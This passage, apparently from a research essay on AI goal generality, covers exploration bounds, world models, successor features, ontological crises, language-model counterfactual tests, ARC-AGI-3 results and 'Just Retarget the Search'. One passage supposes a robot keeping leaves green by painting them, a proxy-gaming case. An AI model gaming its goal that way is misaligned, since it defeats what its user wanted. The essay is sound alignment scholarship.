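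"Neutral over the goals that matter" is therefore a usable notion if testers name the goals before they see the results, and judge each goal's difficulty without relying on how the tested system performs. Otherwise they could make almost any system look neutral by leaving out the goals it fails at. They don't need to agree on how to weight the goals, because weights don't affect neutrality, although they usually affect overall rankings. In the example at the start of this section, if the three goals are equally difficult, B is neutral over them and A is not, whatever weight each goal gets. The choice of goals does affect neutrality. If testers add a fourth goal of the same difficulty and B scores 0.1 on it, B is no longer neutral.

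A ranking needs no weights when one system beats another on every goal in the set. This can happen only if the set is limited. Leike and Hutter prove that, across all computable environments, no agent does at least as well as another in every environment and better in at least one. When two agents first act differently, some environment rewards one agent's choice forever and punishes the other's, and another environment does the reverse.

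The right set of goals also depends on the argument the measurement is meant to support. If the argument is about misuse, testers can list many of the relevant goals, because malicious people must be able to describe what they want. Soares's argument is about goals that training produces by accident. LeCun's point about unimaginable problems applies more strongly there, since a test built from goals people can think of may leave out the one a system acquires.

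## What does it cost to build an agent that can pursue any goal?

An agent that can pursue many goals needs more resources than an agent built for one, whatever set of goals testers choose. Millidge's *Orthogonality is expensive* explains why by comparing two kinds of design.

Suppose a warehouse robot has a separate world model, reward function and planner, and the planner looks for the actions with the best predicted results. If its owner replaces the reward function, the robot can use the same knowledge of the warehouse to sort boxes by size instead of destination. A second robot has an amortized policy, which stores the results of past planning. It reacts to each situation without planning, but everything it has stored concerns the old goal.

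The second robot needs much less computation to run. A planner that compares every sequence of five moves, with ten possible actions at each move, has to check 100,000 sequences before it acts, while an amortized policy needs one pass through a neural network. Training on reward alone saves even more, because the robot doesn't have to learn facts about the warehouse that don't affect the reward. But those facts may matter for another goal, and the robot can't recover them from what it has learned.

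Millidge concludes that full separation of the parts is one end of a trade-off, and that neither people nor deep-learning systems reach it. He thinks the slope of the trade-off will help determine whether the future has a few very general systems or many specialized ones, but he doesn't estimate the slope. He attributes the trade-off to the no-free-lunch theorem, but that theorem doesn't apply to a planner that can inspect its reward function.

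Commenters objected that the orthogonality thesis is a claim about which agents are possible, and that Millidge's argument is about something else. He had said only in a footnote that he meant orthogonality at run time, not in design. He moved the footnote into the main text and suggested "well factoredness" as a better name for his subject. The objection is correct, and his argument is not evidence against orthogonality in design.

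### The price in data

One requirement is experience, and theorists have calculated how much an agent needs. *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2020) divides learning into two phases. The agent first explores an environment without any reward. It then receives a reward function, possibly chosen by an adversary, and must find a nearly optimal policy without exploring further.

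Their algorithm first creates its own rewards. For each state, it gives the agent a reward of 1 for getting there and 0 otherwise, and so learns policies that reach that state as often as possible. It then mixes all these policies, uses the mixture to collect data, and estimates how likely each action is to lead to each next state. The agent can ignore states it could hardly ever reach, because they contribute almost nothing to the total reward for any goal. Given a reward function, an ordinary planning algorithm then uses the estimated probabilities to find a policy.

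Let S be the number of states, A the number of actions, H the number of steps in an episode, and ε the largest acceptable shortfall from the best possible total reward. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the number of episodes the agent needs is

one known reward: H²SA/ε²

any reward, revealed later: between H²S²A/ε² and H⁵S²A/ε²

The second line has an extra factor of S because an agent that doesn't yet know its reward function has to learn more about each action. Suppose an action can lead to any of many end states with nearly equal probability. If the agent knows its reward function, it needs only the action's average reward, which it can estimate with about 1/ε² tries. If it could be given any reward function later, it needs the probability of each end state, because the reward could be high for any combination of them. Estimating all the probabilities well enough takes about S/ε²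 tries. Jin and colleagues build an environment in which the agent faces this problem in a number of states proportional to S, with A actions in each, which gives S²A/ε². No exploration method can avoid the extra factor in that environment.

An agent needs far less data if it only has to pursue a limited list of goals. In *Task-agnostic Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Ma and Singla (2020) give an algorithm that explores without rewards and then finds nearly optimal policies for N goals. It needs at most about log(N) × H⁵SA/ε² episodes, and they prove that some dependence on log N is unavoidable. The dependence is only logarithmic because the chance of a badly wrong estimate for any one goal falls exponentially with more data, so a little more data keeps all N estimates accurate at once. Learning the goals separately would take N times as many episodes as learning one.

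Weighted mixtures of known objectives fall between a fixed list of goals and every possible goal. A warehouse might have to balance speed, energy use and breakages, and its managers might change the weights every day. Wu and Braverman (2020), in *Accommodating Picky Customers*, show that an agent can prepare for every weighting of d known objectives with an amount of exploration that grows with d or the number of states S, whichever is smaller. Preparing for three objectives therefore takes only about three times as much exploration as preparing for one, even though they can be weighted in infinitely many ways.

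To see the size of these differences, suppose the warehouse has 1,000 states, the robot has 10 actions, and ε is 0.1. The table ignores the horizon H, constants and all logarithms except log N.

| Goals the robot must be ready for | Formula | Episodes |
|---|---|---|
| One known goal | SA/ε² | 1 million |
| Any weighting of 3 known objectives | 3SA/ε² | 3 million |
| A list of 1,000 goals | log(1,000) × SA/ε² | 7 million |
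| The same 1,000 goals, learned separately | 1,000 × SA/ε² | 1 billion |
| Any goal whatever | S²A/ε² | 1 billion |

The figure of 7 million overstates how much data the list of goals requires. The full bound adds log N to another logarithm, which is about 26 here if we accept a 5% risk of failure. Since log(1,000) is about 7, preparing for a thousand goals takes only about a quarter more data than preparing for one.

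The last row and the third row are closely related. Jin and colleagues' proof uses a set of reward functions whose number grows exponentially with S, and the logarithm of such a number is proportional to S. Preparing for every goal therefore takes as much data as preparing for a very long list of goals. Fewer than 2³⁰¹ goals have a description of 300 bits or less, which is about 37 characters of plain text, and the natural logarithm of 2³⁰¹ is about 209. In a world of a million states, an agent could prepare for all of those goals with roughly 209 times the data for one goal, while preparing for every goal would take a million times the data for one. Most of the data needed for full generality is therefore needed only to cover goals with longer descriptions.

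Ridel and Cohen (2026), in *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration*, give more exact figures for environments whose rules may change from one step to the next. They prove that preparing for any reward takes at least about H³S²A/ε² episodes, which matches the best known algorithm. For a list of rewards whose length is at most some fixed power of S, A and H, the main term is H³SA/ε², the same as for a single goal.

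These results also support design independence, at least for small environments. The bound on the data needed for one known reward is the same for every reward function, so even a strange goal needs no more data than that. For example, the same bound applies to a robot that hides boxes and a robot that delivers them.

These results apply only to environments small enough to list in a table. A robot with a camera will encounter only some of the images it could see, so it can't learn a table even for one goal and has to generalize from what it has seen. *Reward-Free RL is No Harder Than Reward-Aware RL* (2022) proves the claim in its title for linear Markov decision processes, where a fixed list of features determines both the transitions and the rewards. But that assumption excludes any goal the features can't express. The bounds also cover only the amount of experience needed. An agent that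 has explored everything still has to compute a plan for each new goal, a computation that amortized policies avoid.

### What one reward leaves out of the world model

An agent trained for one goal may have a world model that is wrong in ways that never affect its performance. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, define which errors are harmless. Many agents plan by repeatedly updating their estimate of each state's value, using the estimated values of the states that might come next:

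T_π[v](s) = E[ r(s, a) + γ v(s′) ]

The policy π chooses the action a, s′ is the next state, v is the current estimate of values, and γ is the discount rate. Two models are value equivalent for a given set of policies and set of functions v if they produce the same update for every pairing of a policy with a v from those sets. Suppose an action takes the robot to aisle 3, but its model predicts aisle 7. If every v in the set gives the two aisles the same value, the mistake doesn't affect planning. It would affect planning if a new goal made aisle 3 more valuable than aisle 7.

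In the warehouse with 1,000 states and 10 actions, a full model contains 10 million probabilities. About 9.99 million of them can vary freely, since the probabilities for each action in each state have to add up to 1. Requiring correct updates for one function v gives one equation for each state and action, or 10,000 equations, which leaves nearly all of the model undetermined. For m policies and k functions, all suitably independent of one another, Grimm and colleagues prove that

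free dimensions ≤ S(SA − mk)

With 10 policies and 100 functions, up to 9 million dimensions may remain free. With 1,000 functions, the bound falls to zero and only the true model remains. Identifying the model therefore takes as many independent functions as there are states, which parallels the extra factor of S in reward-free exploration.

One goal may involve many functions, because the agent's value estimates change as it plans. But a new goal may require nothing more of the model, since a model that gives correct updates for some functions also gives correct updates for every weighted sum of them.

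Grimm and colleagues compared value-equivalent models with models trained to predict the next state, limiting the capacity of both. On small tasks such as navigating four rooms and balancing a pole on a cart, policies based on the value-equivalent models generally earned more reward, especially under the tightest limits. This supports Millidge's claim that specialization is efficient, because a small model that doesn't have to predict everything can more accurately predict what matters.

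MuZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaZero, uses a model of this kind. It learned to play Go, chess, shogi and Atari games without being told the rules. Its model predicts only future rewards, values and choices of action, not what the board or screen will look like. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) analyzes MuZero's training as an example of the principle.

In *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023), He, Moerland and colleagues tested how far MuZero's model can be trusted away from familiar play. They trained 30 agents to balance a pole on a cart, 30 to land a spacecraft and 20 to play the Atari game Breakout. For each agent, they compared the rewards its model predicted with the rewards the same actions earned. The predictions were very accurate for a step or two of the agent's usual behavior, but the errors grew over 5 to 10 steps. They then tested every possible sequence of eight actions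 in the pole task and four in the others. The less likely an agent was to choose a sequence, the worse its model predicted the reward.

The researchers also tested whether an agent could find good actions by searching its model without guidance. MuZero's search is normally guided by a policy network that suggests promising actions. The researchers removed this guidance and replaced the network's value estimates with random play inside the model. Search then worked to some extent in the pole task, though much worse than search with a perfect model, and failed completely in the landing task and Breakout. When they restored the policy network's guidance, planning improved on the network's own choices in the pole and landing tasks but not in Breakout.

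MuZero therefore has a world model and a planner, but much of its competence comes from the policy that guides the planner's search. None of these experiments changed the goal, but a new goal would usually require actions that the old policy rarely chose, and the model is worst at predicting the results of those actions. Replacing only the reward function would probably fail for that reason, even though the design has the parts that Millidge's flexible agent needs.

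*Demystifying MuZero Planning* (2024) is more favorable. It examined two board games and three Atari games, and found that the model became less accurate over longer simulations but that planning corrected for the errors. The model also represented board games better than Atari games. However, the study added a training objective for reconstructing the agent's observations, which encouraged the model to retain details that the reward didn't require. Correcting errors while pursuing the trained goal is also easier than planning for a different goal.

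A model that learns without any reward should be more flexible. In *Learning from Reward-Free Offline Data* (2025), Rudner, LeCun and colleagues trained such a model on recordings of behavior without rewards. They compared planning with this model against reinforcement-learning methods that learn policies directly. The direct methods did best when good data was plentiful. Planning did better in unfamiliar layouts, with less data, and when the agent had to combine parts of different recordings. Planning's advantage therefore depended on how much the test differed from the training data.

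### Competence at many goals requires a world model

Research on reward-free exploration shows that an agent with an accurate world model can plan for any goal in a small environment. *General agents contain world models* proves a partial converse: an agent that is good enough at a wide range of goals must have learned a world model.

The theorem assumes that the environment has finitely many states, that the agent observes its state fully, and that the rules never change. The agent must have at least two actions and be able to get from any state to any other. Its policy takes a goal as an input and has no randomness. A goal is a sequence of up to n steps, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between several such sequences. The agent must succeed at every such goal with a probability of at least (1 − δ) times the best achievable probability, so δ measures how far it falls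 short. If P is the true probability that an action leads from one state to another, then anyone who can query the policy can calculate an estimate P̂ with

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The proof works by offering the agent choices. For example, the robot might have to choose between getting a sticky door to open at most 30 times in 100 attempts and getting it to open more than 30 times, with its first action committing it to one of the two. A competent robot picks the likelier option. By changing the number 30 and watching where the robot switches, an observer can work out how often the robot's choices imply the door will open.

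For a transition with a probability of 0.5, an agent that performs perfectly on goals of up to 51 steps reveals the probability to within 0.1. An agent that achieves only a tenth of the best success rate reveals it to the same accuracy if it does so on goals of up to 501 steps. For rare events, the error can be larger relative to the probability. When the true probability is 0.01, perfect performance on goals of up to 51 steps guarantees an error of no more than 0.02, which is twice the probability, so the agent might treat the event as impossible.

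The guarantee requires competence at every goal in the set, which real agents rarely have. In an experiment with a random environment of 20 states and 5 actions, every agent failed completely at some goals. The researchers could still recover an accurate model on average, and its error shrank as the agents became competent at longer goals. A later paper, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), extends the theorem to policies that involve chance and to worlds the agent only partly observes, and shows that less general agents also suffice. It also shows that if every state looks the same to the agent, the best policies don't depend on the transition probabilities, so nobody can recover those probabilities from the policies.

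The theorem doesn't require the agent to have separate parts. A single network that takes a goal as an input and never plans could satisfy it, as long as its policy contains the information. Amortization can therefore reduce the computation needed for planning without tying an agent to one reward, but the agent must still learn how the environment works.

### What this means for measuring breadth

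The theorem shows that counting the goals an agent can achieve is sometimes a misleading way to measure its breadth. Long goals that depend on different parts of the environment are better evidence of breadth than any number of short ones. The proof recovers a model using only n well-chosen goals. The same paper also considers goals that the agent must achieve with its next action. An environment with 20 states has more than a million such goals, one for each set of acceptable next states, yet the paper proves that an agent could be optimal for all of them without its policy revealing anything about the transition probabilities.

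An observer could instead report the accuracy of the recovered model. This avoids having to choose weights for goals, because the model describes only the environment. But it measures what an agent knows, and optimization power also depends on what the agent can do with its knowledge. An agent might judge the sticky door perfectly and still be poor at getting boxes through it. The theorem shows that a capable planner could extract the model from the policy and use it for any goal in that environment, but not that the agent itself could. The 2026 paper points out that the goals in the original proof mostly test whether an agent can tell which of two events is more likely when it moves at random, and hardly test whether it can find its way around.

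The measure can also be too low. An agent that knows its environment well but plans badly would fail the either-or tests, and so would a strong chess program that takes no instructions. *General agents contain world models* acknowledges the first problem and suggests that examining an agent's internals may reveal knowledge that doesn't show in its behavior.

Breadth across goals also differs from breadth across environments, though universal intelligence combines the two in one score. Suppose a warning light and an alarm in a robot's warehouse always come on together. To pursue any goal there, the robot needs to know only that they occur together. If someone cuts the wire between them, it also needs to know which one triggers the other. The paper concludes that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than adapting to new goals, so a robot could be able to pursue any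 goal in its own warehouse and still fail in another.

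## Can a system optimize for a goal its concepts do not express?

When an environment has too many states to list in a table, an agent has to describe its situation with a limited number of features, which limit the goals it can pursue. Researchers can specify this limit exactly for one family of reinforcement-learning agents.

### Goals as price lists

Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, consider an agent whose reward function changes while its environment stays the same. They write the reward for a step from state s to state s′ as a weighted sum of features:

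r(s, a, s′) = φ(s, a, s′) · w

Here φ is a list of d numbers describing the step, w is a list of d weights, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. Only the weights differ between goals. In one of their examples, an agent makes several goods on a stable production line, and a new goal is a new list of prices.

The agent learns how much of each feature a policy π will collect, with later amounts counting for less. These totals are the policy's successor features:

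ψ_π(s, a) = E[ φ₁ + γφ₂ + γ²φ₃ + … ]

The value of the policy for any list of weights is then ψ_π(s, a) · w. Suppose a bakery robot has one policy that yields 8 loaves and 1 cake, and another that yields 2 loaves and 5 cakes. If a loaf sells for 1 and a cake for 3, the policies are worth 11 and 17. If the price of a cake falls to 1, they are worth 9 and 7, and the robot can calculate this and switch policies without baking anything first. But if the owner wants bread without nuts, no list of prices for loaves and cakes can express that.

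Later agents learn a policy for every list of weights at once. A single network takes the weights, usually written z, as an input and practices with random ones. When a user supplies a reward function, a computer finds the weights that fit it best:

z = the weights that minimize E[ (r(s) − φ(s) · z)² ]

This is ordinary linear regression over the states in the training data. The network then follows its policy for z without further learning or planning. Researchers call this zero-shot reinforcement learning and the agents behavioral foundation models.

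Touati, Rapin and Ollivier (2022) show in *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?* that if training succeeds perfectly, the policy is optimal for every reward that is a weighted sum of the features. For any other reward, the agent pursues the closest weighted sum, which is the reward's projection onto the features. *Which Features are Best for Successor Features?* (2025) adds that the agent's policies depend only on the features' span, the set of all their weighted sums.

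### A house with three rooms

Suppose a house has three rooms that appear equally often in an agent's training data. The agent has two features. The first equals 1 in rooms 1 and 2 and 0 in room 3, and the second equals 1 only in room 3. The agent's policy may use everything its camera records, for example to find a door, but the features that express its goals do not distinguish room 1 from room 2.

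| Reward in rooms 1, 2, 3 | Projection | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 0 | Goes to room 1 or 2, as the goal requires |
| 1, 0, 0 | ½, ½, 0 | Goes to room 1 or 2 and may stay in the wrong one |
| 3, −1, 0 | 1, 1, 0 | Goes to room 1 or 2 and may collect penalties indefinitely |
| 1, −1, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | Has no preference |
| 1, −1, 0.1 | 0, 0, 0.1 | Goes to room 3 for a tenth of the best reward |

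In the fourth row, only the difference between the rooms matters, and it disappears completely. The last row would be harder for an observer to diagnose, because the agent heads straight for room 3 and looks competent.

Yudkowsky's measure shows the loss of power. If each room is equally likely by default, rooms 1 and 3 are equally hard to reach. When told to reach room 3, the agent always succeeds and scores log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. When told to reach room 1, it succeeds only half the time if it chooses at random between rooms 1 and 2, so it averages 0.79 bits. Its optimization power therefore depends on the goal it is given.

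The projection also depends on the training data, because regression gives more weight to states that appear more often. If room 1 appears three times as often as room 2, the reward 1, −1, 0 projects to ½, ½, 0. The agent now seeks out both rooms, although neither the house nor the goal has changed.

### When a poor match is good enough

A projection can lose most of a reward and still produce the right behavior. Touati and colleagues describe a ring of positions on which an agent can move one step either way. Two features, the sine and cosine of the agent's angle, are enough for it to reach any position optimally. On a ring of 12 positions, numbered like a clock, projecting a reward at 3 o'clock onto these features gives a smooth hill that peaks there. The hill has only a sixth of the original reward's squared size, but an agent that climbs it still reaches 3 o'clock.

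If we now reward the agent for being at either 12 o'clock or 6 o'clock, the two hills are mirror images and cancel exactly, so the projection is zero. The agent can't pursue this goal at all, even though it is easier than reaching 12 o'clock alone, since twice as many positions satisfy it. A tester who tried all 12 single destinations would see the agent perform perfectly. A user who noticed the problem could avoid it by choosing one of the two destinations.

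Tu, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models*, prove a bound that explains both cases. Compare the best policy for the true reward with the best policy for its projection:

shortfall ≤ (difference in where the two policies spend their time) × (largest error in the reward)

The shortfall is zero if either factor is zero. At 3 o'clock, the projected reward is badly wrong, but the two policies lead to the same place.

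The fit of the regression partly supports the rival view. It measures how far a goal is from the agent's concepts without relying on the agent's performance, but that distance doesn't reliably predict performance.

Even features that contain all the information needed to define a goal may not be able to express it. In a maze experiment, Touati and colleagues found that an agent using successor features built on its x and y coordinates failed to reach chosen places, even though the coordinates specify its position completely. The method represents rewards as weighted sums of the features, and a weighted sum of x and y can only reward going as far as possible in one direction.

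### Learning the features

Somebody still has to choose the features. Touati and Ollivier (2021), in *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards*, train an agent to find its own. Let M(s, a, s′) be the number of future visits to state s′ that the agent expects after taking action a in state s, with later visits counting for less. The value of an action is then the sum of M(s, a, s′) × r(s′) over all states s′. Their method, which they call a forward-backward representation, trains two networks, F and B, so that

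M(s, a, s′) ≈ F(s, a, z) · B(s′)

leaving out a factor for how often s′ appears in the data. F summarizes where the agent is going, and B summarizes how to get to a state. Substituting this into the sum gives

value = F(s, a, z) · Σ B(s′) r(s′)

Once a user supplies a reward, the agent sets z to the sum on the right and always takes the action with the highest F(s, a, z) · z. That product is the policy's true value for this reward. No single change of action can improve the policy, so it is optimal.

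If F and B matched M perfectly, the argument would hold for every possible reward. *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* (Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach, 2026) proves that a perfect match needs at least as many features as there are pairs of states and actions. A warehouse with 1,000 states and 10 actions would need 10,000 features, and a continuous environment would need infinitely many. With fewer features, the agent's estimates of the best achievable value are arbitrarily wrong for some rewards. Touati and Ollivier acknowledge the same limit: "Any reward uncorrelated to B is treated as 0."

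The loss is easy to calculate for goals with no pattern. If the reward in each of 1,000 states is an independent random number with an average of zero, 100 features preserve, on average, about a tenth of the reward's squared size. People usually choose goals with more structure. Touati and Ollivier expect their method to learn rewards that vary smoothly over long distances first and to blur local details. In a small maze, an agent with 25 features often stopped right next to its goal, and the blurring was much weaker with 75 features.

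They also show how designers can choose what an agent's goals may be about. In a version of the video game Ms. Pac-Man, F received the whole screen but B received only the player's position. The user could then specify any reward that depended only on the player's position, such as reaching one place while avoiding others. The agent had to learn to avoid monsters to achieve these goals, but the user could not have asked it to follow a monster, because that goal depends on where the monster is.

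### Results on benchmarks

Touati and colleagues tested agents of this kind on 13 tasks, such as making a simulated animal run or jump. For comparison, they trained an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm separately on each reward, using the same recorded data. The forward-backward agent averaged 81% of that algorithm's score, and the best agent with separately learned features averaged 74%. The forward-backward agent's lower score may be acceptable given that it can switch goals instantly. But people chose these tasks, and an average over walking and jumping is weak evidence of how well the agent would pursue stranger goals.

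Newer results are more mixed. Zheng and colleagues reimplemented six earlier methods, because previous papers had reported inconsistent results, and compared them with a simplified version of the forward-backward method. The simplified method was best at controlling a four-legged robot, another was best at making a two-legged figure walk and run, and a third was best at moving a cube with a robotic arm, where success rates ranged from 2% to 30%. The methods differ largely in how they learn their features, so the results suggest that each choice of features favors some goals over others.

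Training can also narrow the range of rewards that an agent's features can express. In *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction is a Strong Baseline For Behavioral Foundation Models*, Jajoo, Sikchi and colleagues (2026) trained agents to predict the features of upcoming states. As training went on, the features of different states became more alike, which reduced this range. A penalty for similarity prevented this, and the resulting agents matched or beat agents trained with more complicated methods. An agent trained only to predict its own features may therefore lose the ability to pursue some goals without anybody intending it.

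Failures can also come from how a reward is converted into a list of weights. Tu and colleagues changed only this conversion and left the trained agents' features and policies alone. Ordinary regression fits the reward in every state, so if only a few states in a large maze carry a reward, it mostly fits the states without one. Their method starts from the regression's weights and adjusts them so that high-reward states stand out from the rest, which preserves the most important part of the preference ordering.

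On nine navigation and manipulation tasks, this raised the forward-backward agent's average success rate from 40.8% to 44.8%, and that of another agent, TD-JEPA, from 32.6% to 45.3%. An agent can thus score poorly because the goal was badly translated into concepts it already has. But no method of choosing weights could help the agent in the three-room house, because every choice gives rooms 1 and 2 the same reward.

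More features don't always help. Tu and colleagues trained agents for one maze with different numbers of features but the same number of reward samples to set the weights. With ordinary regression, the success rate fell from 74.3% with 50 features to 9.2% with 500. With their method, it stayed between about 80% and 88%.

They also compared their agent, which accepts any reward function, with one trained specifically to reach chosen states. Both agents learned features in the same way. The flexible agent succeeded 39.1% of the time and the specialist 37.7%, so flexibility did not lower overall success on these tasks, though the specialist was better at some manipulation tasks.

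### When an agent's concepts change

So far the agent's features have stayed fixed. An agent that keeps learning may replace them, and its old goal may not have a clear meaning in terms of the new ones. Peter de Blanc described this problem in 2011 and called it an ontological crisis. If a goal is defined over the states of one model of the world, the agent has to translate the goal before it can plan with another model. De Blanc looked for translations that match each old state to new states that respond similarly to actions.

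Suppose the agent in the three-room house has the goal of being where the first feature equals 1, and then learns to distinguish room 1 from room 2. The goal could now mean being in either room, or only in room 1 if the agent had always gone there. If both rooms respond to actions in the same way, de Blanc's approach doesn't determine which is right. People face similar choices. For example, someone who wanted to save souls and no longer believes in them has to decide what, if anything, she was trying to protect.

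An ontological crisis need not make an agent less powerful. Once the agent settles on an interpretation of its goal, it may pursue the new goal as well as it pursued the old one, or better. But a tester who still scored it by another interpretation would see its score drop, and might mistake the change of goal for a loss of ability.

Wentworth calls a related difficulty in giving goals to machines the pointers problem. People mostly care about things in their own models of the world, not about what their senses register. A gardener who wants healthy plants cares about health, which she infers from leaves, soil and weather. To give a robot this goal, she has to find what corresponds to health in the robot's model, and there may be nothing that does. She could label thousands of photographs, but if the robot represents only the color of leaves, it will learn to keep leaves green, which it might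 do by painting them. It would then be optimizing very effectively for the nearest goal it can express, and that could be worse for her than if it did nothing.

### Values and beliefs that do not separate

Jessica Taylor's 2024 obliqueness thesis falls between the view that an agent's values are independent of its intelligence and the view that sufficiently intelligent agents all arrive at the same values. Taylor argues that values depend partly on concepts, which change as an agent learns, so an agent does not divide neatly into a part that changes with intelligence and a part that doesn't.

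Forward-backward agents illustrate this on a small scale. B determines which rewards a user can express, and the agent also combines B with F to predict where it will go. F predicts the future only for policies that serve goals expressible through B. Zheng and colleagues point out that the representations and the policy depend on each other during training, and the method failed to converge to the correct answer in an environment with only three states. Such an agent has no complete, goal-free world model to which someone could attach an arbitrary reward.

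The size of a mind also limits which goals it can have. A nematode worm with 302 neurons can avoid heat but can't want a better job, because nothing in its nervous system represents jobs. Larger brains can represent more, but any agent that is part of the world is smaller than the world, so it can't represent every distinction in it.

These limits barely weaken the orthogonality thesis. Bostrom already allowed that a very simple system may be unable to hold a complicated goal. Barreto and colleagues note that a designer can include any reward function as one of the features, which lets the agent express it exactly. A suitable agent therefore exists for every goal that fits in a feature, so design independence still holds. The limits apply instead to run-time independence.

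### Acquiring the missing concept

A capable system might learn the concepts it lacks. The agent in the three-room house could add a feature that separates rooms 1 and 2 once a user rewarded one and penalized the other. Its best fit without that feature would leave a large error, indicating that a feature was missing.

Tu and colleagues' experiments include a method that does something similar. When a new reward doesn't fit the features, it trains a small extra network to predict the difference and adjusts the agent's weights accordingly. With 20 episodes of practice for each task, it averaged 20.8% across five types of features. The same agents averaged 28.7% without practice, so the extra learning made them worse. Twenty episodes is very little, and Jajoo and colleagues cite earlier work in which adapting an agent's weights improved performance by 10% to 40%. Still, the ability to learn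 a missing concept doesn't make the goal as easy to pursue as one the agent could already express.

A system can also define new concepts in terms of old ones. Ten yes-or-no features can distinguish 1,024 kinds of situation. Weighted sums of those features, plus a constant, cover only an 11-dimensional family of rewards, but arbitrary functions of them cover all 1,024 dimensions. Combining concepts this way would let the agent on the ring seek 12 o'clock or 6 o'clock. It would not help the agent in the house, because none of that agent's features differ between rooms 1 and 2.

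Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis offers a more general reason for optimism. Most details of a physical system affect only their immediate surroundings, but a few summaries, such as the temperature of a gas, help predict things far away. According to the hypothesis, many different kinds of minds will learn these summaries because they all live in the same world. If so, a capable AI would have most of the concepts people use to express their goals, and redirecting it would rarely require new ones.

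The forward-backward method fits this hypothesis, since its features keep long-range structure and blur local details. The benchmark results fit it less well, because methods trained on the same data learned features that suited different goals. These agents are small, though, and their designers gave them different training objectives, so the results provide little evidence about large systems that learn from much of human culture. The hypothesis also doesn't cover every goal. A person may care a great deal about a local detail that is useless for predicting almost anything else, such as which of two identical-looking rings belonged to her grandmother.

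### Changed rules in language models

Researchers can't calculate which goals a language model can express, because it has no short list of features to work from. Instead, they have changed the rules of familiar tasks and measured the drop in performance. In 2023, Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues tested GPT-4 and other models on 11 such counterfactual tasks. In one, the models added numbers in base 9, which uses only the digits 0 to 8. In that system, 15 + 14 is 30 rather than 29, because 5 + 4 makes one group of nine with nothing left over.

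The model reads and writes digits in both base 10 and base 9, so its environment is the same and only the correct answer changes. The steps for adding differ only in when to carry, so the two tasks are about equally difficult by a standard that doesn't depend on the model. GPT-4 did much worse in base 9 than in base 10, though better than chance. Wu and colleagues also found that the models often understood the changed rules.

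If so, the drop is weak evidence of a missing concept. A model that can explain base 9 has the concept and can express the goal, but it seems to lack practice, because its training text contains far more sums in base 10. In Millidge's terms, much of its arithmetic skill was amortized for base 10.

Later studies disagreed about how to interpret such drops. In 2024, Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell gave people and GPT models puzzles about patterns of letters, using alphabets in an unfamiliar order. People's scores held up much better than the models'. Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu replied that the models had trouble counting positions in the new alphabet, and that GPT-4 did about as well as people when it could run computer code. On that account, the models understood the goal but lacked a simple skill needed to reach it. Newer models have long since surpassed the ones in all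 these studies.

### Unstated goals in ARC-AGI-3

In all these experiments, users specify the goal. Even zero-shot agents need a description of the reward or examples of it, and Touati and colleagues gave theirs 10,000 samples for most tasks. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the design of such agents makes them unsuited to succeeding at a new task on the first attempt with no prior data. In *Exploration and Online Transfer with Behavioral Foundation Models*, Bagot, Lefort and Matignon (2026) note that if the reward comes directly from a user's reactions, the agent has to act to find out what earns it. They propose using the agent's existing policies to explore.

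The benchmark ARC-AGI-3 tests this kind of discovery by putting a system into unfamiliar interactive games without explaining the rules or the goal. People can solve all the games. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the benchmark in March 2026, the best frontier model scored 0.50%, according to the foundation's revised figures. In July, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16%, and in September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%.

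The September score is in dispute because it depends on the harness, the software that passes observations to a model and manages its record of past events. The 62.7% score comes from the foundation's Standard harness, which handles every company's models the same way. On the same day, the foundation also reported 99.9% for the same model with a harness that uses context-management features designed by OpenAI. OpenAI says the model "saturates" the benchmark, while the foundation treats the lower score as the fair comparison with other models.

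The Standard harness is better for comparing models, since otherwise one model gets help that the others lack, but the higher figure may be more useful for judging what a complete system can do, because users can also run a model with better software. The rise since March is far too large for the choice of harness to explain, because even the lower figure is more than a hundred times the March score.

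The same model scored 37 percentage points lower on the Standard harness than on the other. A missing concept can't easily explain this gap, because the model presumably had the same concepts in both tests. It more likely managed what it had already seen poorly on the Standard harness. As with Tu and colleagues' change to the regression, better use of existing concepts was enough to raise the score.

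The rise from 0.50% to 62.7% is strong evidence that systems have become much better at working out unfamiliar rules and goals while they run. It counts against versions of the rival view in which a system can succeed only at goals that closely resemble ones it has already met. But it doesn't show that the systems formed new concepts. A player can understand a new game by combining familiar ideas, such as keys, doors and moving objects, and people can solve every game, so none of the games requires ideas that people lack. The scores also come from different models, so some of the improvement may come from concepts or habits that the newer ones learned in training.

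ARC-AGI-3 also changes the rules and the goal together, as universal intelligence does, so a tester can't tell from a low score on one game whether the rules or the goal caused the trouble. To isolate the effect of the goal, a tester could let a system master one game and then ask it to pursue other outcomes that are equally hard to reach. Some of those outcomes should depend on details that never mattered for winning, which the system's concepts are most likely to omit.

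## Do trained networks contain a search that can be pointed at a new goal?

Someone who could read and edit a trained network's internals might be able to change its goal directly. *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (Wentworth, 2022) proposes this as a way to align AI and calls it "Just Retarget the Search".

Wentworth assumes that training produces an internal search process that takes a goal and returns a plan, much as a route planner takes a destination. Researchers would find the network's concept of what they want, such as the user's intention, and make it the input to the search. They would no longer have to train the right goal into the network, but would still have to choose one that is safe to pursue. He also doubts that the method is robust enough for a superintelligence.

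The proposal needs three things to be true of the network:

- *A separable search*: one process finds plans for many goals, and researchers can tell it apart from the rest of the network.
- *A goal slot*: the current goal has a location in the network, and changing what is there changes what the search looks for.
- *An expressible goal*: the network's concepts can represent the new goal.

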